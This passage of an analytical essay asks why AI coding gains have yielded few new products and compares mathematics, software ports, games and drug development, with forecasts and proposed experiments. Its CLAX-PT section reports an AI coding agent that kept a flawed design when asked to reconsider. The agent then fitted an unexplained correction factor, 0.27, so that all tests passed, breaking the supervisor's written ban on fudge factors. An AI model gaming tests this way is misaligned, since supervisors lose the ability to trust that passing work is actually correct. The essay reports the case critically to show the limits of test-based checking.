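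In a third case, 16 Claude agents working in parallel at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. It has about 100,000 lines and can build the Linux kernel. Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, considers this an ideal job for agents because they could compare their output with that of GCC, an established compiler, and only had to match it.

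An existing product is less useful as a guide when nobody fully compares the new version with it. Malo and colleagues describe a project called Craft, in which agents produced versions of 12 applications in 12 days. Nobody has verified that these versions are complete or reliable.

Ports also have little chance of becoming headline outputs. Even if the Bun port went perfectly, its users got the tool they already had, perhaps in a faster or safer version. A port is easy to check because the old program already does what the new one is supposed to do. The developer of a new game has no such program to compare it with.

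### Passing the tests and still being wrong

Tests can be misleading even when there is an established program to copy. Nguyen, a physicist, spent 12 working days in April 2026 supervising Claude Code as it built CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. He tested it against CLASS-PT, an older program that makes the same predictions.

By his count, the agent fixed 10 of 15 problems on its own by working until the tests passed, and two more with his hints. It then got stuck, spending 33 of the project's 57 sessions adjusting numbers in a design that could not represent the physics. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern in the positions of galaxies, and their movement blurs that pattern by different amounts in different directions. The agent's design assumed the blurring was the same in every direction.

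Nguyen asked the agent to reconsider its design, but it kept the old one. When he told it about the uneven blurring, it rebuilt that part in a single session. The largest errors fell from 8–86% to 1–2%.

To remove the remaining error, the agent added a correction factor and tried values between 0 and 1. With 0.27, all nine sets of predictions came within 1% of the older program's, and every test passed. But 0.27 did not correspond to anything in the theory or in CLASS-PT. The agent had chosen it to fit one set of assumptions about the universe, so the program would have made wrong predictions under others.

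A simpler program can fail in the same way. Suppose a shop's till should add 20% tax but adds only 17%. A programmer tests it on a £100 sale, sees that the total is £3 too low, and makes the till add £3 to every bill. The test now passes, but a customer who spends £200 still pays £3 too little.

Nguyen caught the error by asking what the number 0.27 meant. His written rules had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent had treated the number as an ordinary parameter in an existing formula. The correct formula took three lines of code and needed no tuned values.

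This is one project with one supervisor and models from early 2026. Nguyen acknowledges that better tests might also have caught the mistake, and he recommends automatically changing each tuned number and testing the program under more conditions. The harder problem was seeing which tests were missing, which required someone who knew enough physics.

In mathematics too, a computer check may not cover a paper's main result. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with some Lean code. In about 38 of 290 cases, that code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Buzzard's post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The code is correct, and OpenAI never said the code proved the whole conjecture, but someone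 who read only "checked in Lean" could easily think it did.

A mathematician can find this gap by comparing two short statements. Nobody can write such a short, complete statement of what makes a galaxy model physically right, let alone what makes a game good.

### Other advantages of mathematics

Cheap checking is only one reason mathematics might have moved first. The table compares it with other kinds of work.

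| Work | What counts as success | How people check it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problem | A proof of an agreed statement | A proof checker, in minutes or hours | Computing power |
| Port of a program | The same behaviour as before | Tests and comparison with the old version | Engineers to maintain it |
| Scientific software | Right answers for the right reasons | Tests and an expert's judgment | A sound theory and data |
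| New game | Players enjoy it and buy it | Playtests, then sales | Art, marketing and players' time |
| New drug | Patients get better without serious harm | Years of trials | Laboratories, patients and a regulator |

Mathematics has advantages over drug development besides results that a computer can check. People chose the problems long ago, so a model only has to solve them. A proof needs no experiment or licence, and it counts as a success even if only a few specialists read it. Comparing the two fields therefore can't show how much of the difference in AI's output comes from computer checking.

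Skill at proving theorems may also not carry over to other work. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Good product work depends on noticing what people want, which proving theorems does not require.

Comparisons within one field are more informative because they hold more of these differences constant. In software, agents can port hundreds of thousands of lines in days or months when the old program's behavior defines what counts as correct. They do less well when a change must also meet a maintainer's standards, as on FrontierCode, or when a task calls for judgment, as many of Epoch AI's tasks do. None of this work involves regulators or experiments, so the pattern is better evidence for the verification explanation than the contrast with drugs is. But the ports are selected successes and the benchmarks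 include failures, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference.

The October mathematics papers suggest a more limited role for automatic checking. More than half had no Lean code, so a model can evidently produce serious results without it. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean makes papers more reliable, because three papers chosen at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

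Results from computer security also suggest that easy checking doesn't speed up all discoveries equally. Researchers can often confirm a flaw in a program by triggering it. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the discovery of flaws has sped up, but generally less for severe ones. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has also grown much more slowly than the number of known flaws. AI is credited with most of the extra discoveries in some programs but only a small share in others, including Firefox, so the speedup may have other causes too.

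The mathematical results disprove the general claim that AI cannot produce anything major, so anyone who still expects it to fail at drugs or games needs a reason specific to those fields. Even well-informed people had underestimated AI. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

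Slow verification is a good explanation for why AI coding gains have not yet produced new drugs. It explains less about games, because although only people can judge the result, a playtest takes an afternoon and a studio can run many. It explains very little about consumer platforms, where checking whether an app works is much easier than getting people to switch to it.

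## What each view predicts and which observations would separate them

All four explanations fit a year in which developers released far more software but few of the new products became famous. Their predictions for later years differ more.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2030

The total number of releases is a poor test of the four explanations. At November's rate, Steam would add about 63,000 games in 2027, nearly double the 2026 total, but beginners could sustain that rate whichever explanation is right. Releases by established developers, meaning those who had published something before 2025, would be a better test.

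The table shows the change since 2025 that each explanation predicts. The ranges are rough judgments, but they are narrow enough for data to contradict them. "Total use" means downloads of new apps and games in their first three months. A "small-team hit" is a game made by three people or fewer that sells 200,000 copies in its first year. That is roughly 6,700 Steam reviews, using Haro's rule of thumb of about 30 sales per review.

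| Change since 2025 | Small coding gains | Slow human work | More time needed | Scarce audiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases by established developers, 2027 | 0–25% | 0–25% | 25–50% | Over 50% |
| Releases by established developers, 2030 | 0–50% | 0–50% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| Total use, 2027 | 0–10% | 0–10% | 10–25% | 0–10% |
| Total use, 2030 | 0–25% | 0–25% | Over 50% | 0–10% |
| Small-team hits, 2027 | 0–25% | 25–50% | Over 50% | Larger teams lose as many as small teams gain |
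| Small-team hits, 2030 | 0–50% | 50–100% | Over 100% | Larger teams lose as many as small teams gain |

Whether coding gains are small or slow human work is holding up releases, the forecast for releases is the same. Release counts therefore can't show which explanation is right, but a new trial of coding speed could. If a 2027 trial found that professionals code three times as fast with AI, the gains would no longer be small, but human work could still be delaying releases.

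The view that large results need more time predicts that most changes will come after 2027, when the first big games planned around agents are due. That view would be hard to defend if total use in 2030 were still within 10% of its 2025 level. Only the scarce-audience view predicts that established developers will release much more while total use stays flat.

All four views make the same forecast for drugs up to 2030. At average speed, a drug that entered laboratory testing in January 2026 would finish Phase 2 in spring 2032 and reach the market in late 2035. Coding agents therefore can't change the industry's Phase 2 success rate much by 2030, and it should stay near 28%. Regulators will probably approve no drug mainly credited to AI by the end of 2027, and between zero and three by the end of 2030. Any approved drugs would come from older drug-design models. At industry success rates,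 Rentosertib has roughly an even chance of approval, or somewhat less because Insilico skipped the larger Phase 2 trial.

AI-designed drugs might beat the industry's Phase 2 success rate, but it would take a long time to be sure. Reliably distinguishing a true success rate of 40% from one of 28% takes about 115 completed Phase 2 trials. Boston Consulting Group counted only 75 drugs and vaccines from AI companies that had entered human trials of any phase (Fortune, 2025).

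### Forecasts that have come due

In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. This came true at Anthropic about a year late, and the forecast was much less accurate for the software industry as a whole.

According to Video Games Chronicle's *Elon Musk says his xAI company will release a ‘great AI-generated game’*, Musk said in 2025 that xAI's game studio would release "a great AI-generated game before the end of next year", meaning by the end of 2026. He was replying to someone who had posted a video of an imaginary war game on X that October, made with an xAI tool, and predicted that the company's Grok models would one day generate games as people played them.

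Since then, xAI's models have produced game demonstrations. Jin (2026), in *Grok 4.6 за 48 часов создал 3D-шутер*, reported in August that Musk had shown off a 3D shooter that Grok 4.6 built in 48 hours. A month later, Grok 4.7 made a game in the style of *Grand Theft Auto* from a single prompt, according to Allan (2026) in *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)*, and Musk promised photorealistic games after the release of a stronger coding model. But xAI's studio does not appear to have released any game by early December. It could still release a small game before the deadline, but a great one looks very unlikely.

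Demis Hassabis has missed one date for starting human trials of AI-designed drugs and will probably miss another. In January 2025 he hoped for "some AI-designed drugs in the clinic by the end of the year" and said this was the plan, according to Quartz's *Google-backed, AI-developed drugs are headed to trial by 2026, DeepMind CEO says*. A year later he moved the first trials to the end of 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that he has since told Bloomberg he "misspoke" and had meant pre-clinical trials, which Isomorphic Labs had begun. His explanation doesn't fit well with his words, because "in the clinic" normally means in human trials.

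Isomorphic still had no drug in human trials on 17 November 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026), and its funding announcement gave no date for the first dose. At average speed, even a drug that entered Phase 1 that December would not reach patients until early 2034.

Sceptics have also been wrong. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, and a panel of more than 300 AI experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium problems by 2030. The median answer was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis the following autumn.

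Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The panel's 20% scores 0.63. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the institute interviewed, had said 40%, which scores 0.36. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, did best, with a score of 0.20. In July 2025 they gave a 55% chance that AI would solve one of the problems between 2025 and 2029, according to Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*

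The panel could still turn out to be right on a technicality. Its question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes and waits at least two years after a proof is published before awarding one. Mayland points out that seven years passed between publication and the award for the one problem solved earlier. A similar delay would push recognition of the 2026 proofs past 2030, making the low forecast correct even though it underestimated AI.

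Manifold's traders were too pessimistic about AI-designed drugs passing Phase 1. In July 2025, they gave a 19% chance that a drug designed with the help of a system like AlphaFold would do so by the end of the year. Manifold's *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system pass* resolved to yes because GB-0895, a possible asthma drug, had moved on to Phase 3. The traders were too optimistic about final approval. In January 2025, they gave a 30% chance that the FDA would approve an AI-designed drug by December, according to Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?*, but the FDA approved none.

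### Live questions about drugs and games

Several open forecasting questions cover new games and drugs. Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, has one on whether xAI will release a video game before 2027. Even a simple browser game would count under the rules, which Solflare reproduces in *Will xAI release a video game before 2027?* Manifold has questions on FDA approvals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports experts' forecasts of how much of the 2040 revenue from newly approved US drugs will come from drugs that AI discovered using methods that became available after 2022.

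| Question | Forecast | When forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will xAI release any video game before 2027? | 25% | Mid-2026 |
| Will the FDA approve an AI-developed cure for a major incurable illness before 2030? | 55% | December 2025 |
| How many AI-generated drugs will the FDA approve by the end of 2030? | 16 | December 2025 |
| What share of new-drug revenue in 2040 will come from AI-discovered drugs? | Over half, according to the most optimistic quarter of experts; under 10%, according to the least optimistic quarter | 2025 |

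The estimate of 16 approvals looks far too high. At average speed, a drug has to enter Phase 3 by about the middle of 2027 to be approved by the end of 2030. About half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 succeed, so 16 approvals would require about 32 AI-generated drugs to reach that stage within the next few months, and very few are close. Rentosertib may not count even if it succeeds, because its Phase 3 trial is in China and the question is about FDA approval.

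The 55% for a cure is even harder to justify. Manifold's market *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure* requires a complete cure that works in more than half of cases, for a condition that affects at least a million people and had no cure before. At average speed, a drug approved in time would already have been in Phase 3 by mid-2026. The FDA sometimes moves much faster for serious diseases, and the market's rules are lenient about how much of the work AI must have done, but about 5% seems more reasonable.

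Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, made a more plausible forecast. He said in 2025 that fully AI-designed drugs could reach patients within five to six years, or by 2030 or 2031, according to MedPath's *Insilico Medicine Predicts First AI-Designed Drugs to Reach Market by 2030*. Rentosertib is on schedule to meet that forecast if its trial succeeds.

A better question about games than Kalshi's would be how many small-team hits in 2027 come from developers who say AI wrote most of the code. *Slotbound* is the only clear case from 2026. Having three or more such hits in 2027 seems more likely than not, because many more people are now making games this way.

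### Whether AI will take over review and product judgment

If software can do the later work as well as people, human work will stop limiting the pace. The company that He and colleagues studied would be a good place to test this, because it let about nine times as many pull requests through without human review. In 2028, researchers could compare how long developers take to change that code with how long they take to change code that a person reviewed.

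That comparison would be flawed because developers probably sent the riskiest changes to people. A company could avoid this by randomly assigning half of its routine changes to human review and half to automated review alone for six months. If the two groups caused about as many faults over the next year and took about as long to modify, human review of routine changes would not be worth the wait. Sceptics would be right about review if the code that no person had reviewed took steadily longer to modify.

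Product judgment needs a different test. Researchers could have AI models and experienced publishers predict which of 300 unreleased Steam games will ever have ten people playing at once. About a quarter of new games do, so there would be enough successes to compare the two sets of predictions. If the models did as well as the publishers, a studio could use them to drop weak ideas before spending months on them, but it would still need people, or better models, to come up with strong ideas.

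### Whether unused apps are poor or merely unseen

An app store could settle most of this disagreement by promoting apps at random. It could take 2,000 new apps with fewer than ten ratings, pick half at random, show each of those to the same number of visitors, and count how many people were still using each of the 2,000 apps a month later.

Suppose 15 of every 100 people who install a well-known app still use it after a month. If the figure for the featured unknown apps were 12, most of them would be decent products that nobody had found, and better recommendations could bring them users. If the figure were 2, the apps would be poor because they lacked human testing and polishing.

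Researchers could run a rougher version without a store's help by advertising the apps themselves. At 30 cents an install, about what the developer of *Fallmatch* paid, 100 installs for each of 1,000 apps would cost $30,000. People who click on advertisements may be less interested than people who search for an app, so the researchers would also have to advertise some well-known apps for comparison.

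Platforms that host many games could run the experiment continuously. Astrocade, where users make casual games with AI, had 10 million monthly players by October 2026 (Takahashi, 2026, *Astrocade hits 10M monthly players for its AI-assisted UGC casual games platform*). It could show a random sample of new games to some of those players and see which ones they return to.

Astrocade could also be the new consumer platform that seems to be missing. It is still far smaller than the best-known platforms, and monthly player counts include people who try one game and leave. If it had 100 million monthly players by the end of 2027, the claim that AI coding has produced no mass platform would be out of date.

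### Whether the gap between code and releases narrows

Demirer and colleagues expect releases to catch up as tools take over more stages, but their figures so far show a wider gap with the more autonomous tools. The gain in releases was 28% as large as the gain in commits with autocomplete, but only 18% as large with supervised agents. This is because agents doubled autocomplete's effect on releases but tripled its effect on commits.

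Repeating the GitHub study with the tools of late 2026 would show whether this has changed. A ratio still near 20% would support the view that human work limits the pace. A ratio above 50% would mean that agents were doing much of the later work too, and that the shortage of finished software should shrink as models improve. The repeated study should also count the new features in each release, since teams may add more to each release instead of releasing more often.

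Repeating the study would be harder than doing it the first time. A comparison group from a year earlier would no longer work well, because many developers were already using agents by 2025. Researchers could use a group from 2024 instead, but much else has changed since then. People who first tried an agent in late 2026 are also probably less keen than the early adopters. In a cleaner design, large companies would randomly give some teams the newest models and a generous budget, while other teams kept their existing tools for about 30 weeks.

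### What missing products imply about AI progress

The lack of a product is strong evidence against AI's abilities only if capable AI would probably have produced one by now. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be very good or mediocre at discovering drugs. Suppose also that the chance of an approved AI-discovered drug by December 2026 was 2% if AI is very good at this and 1% if it is mediocre. Seeing no such drug by then should lower the forecaster's confidence that AI is very good at discovering drugs from 50% to only 49.7%.

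Small games take months to make, so a lack of hits that depend on AI coding is stronger evidence than a lack of products that take longer. Suppose ten or more such hits had an 80% chance of appearing by now if AI is very good at making games, and a 30% chance if it is mediocre. Only one is clearly known. If ten or more would certainly have been recognised, a forecaster who began 50% confident that AI is very good at making games should now be 22% confident. But developers often keep quiet about using AI. If there was an even chance that so many hits would have gone unrecognised, the forecaster's confidence should fall only to 41%.

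These updates apply to particular abilities, so a shortage of good AI-made games is a reason to doubt AI's sense of what players enjoy, but not its ability to prove theorems. Results did appear in areas where they could come quickly and a computer could check them. In 2025, the average expert in the survey by Murphy and colleagues gave a 28% chance that AI would improve little by 2030. The mathematical results of 2026 make that much less likely, and the lack of new drugs is not a reason to raise the estimate again.

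A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect AI's abilities to improve quickly and its use to spread slowly. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He was more optimistic than the median expert about the Millennium problems, but he expected driverless cars to provide only 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the experts' 7.3%. He gave the lower figure because companies must expand city by city and satisfy regulators as they go.

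Forecasts of rapid AI progress often assume that AI will speed up AI research. Hit games and new medicines are poor evidence about that, because an AI laboratory can use a better training method without finding customers or running a clinical trial. The gap between the large increase in code and the small increase in software releases is more relevant, because more code may likewise speed up AI research only a little if people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results.
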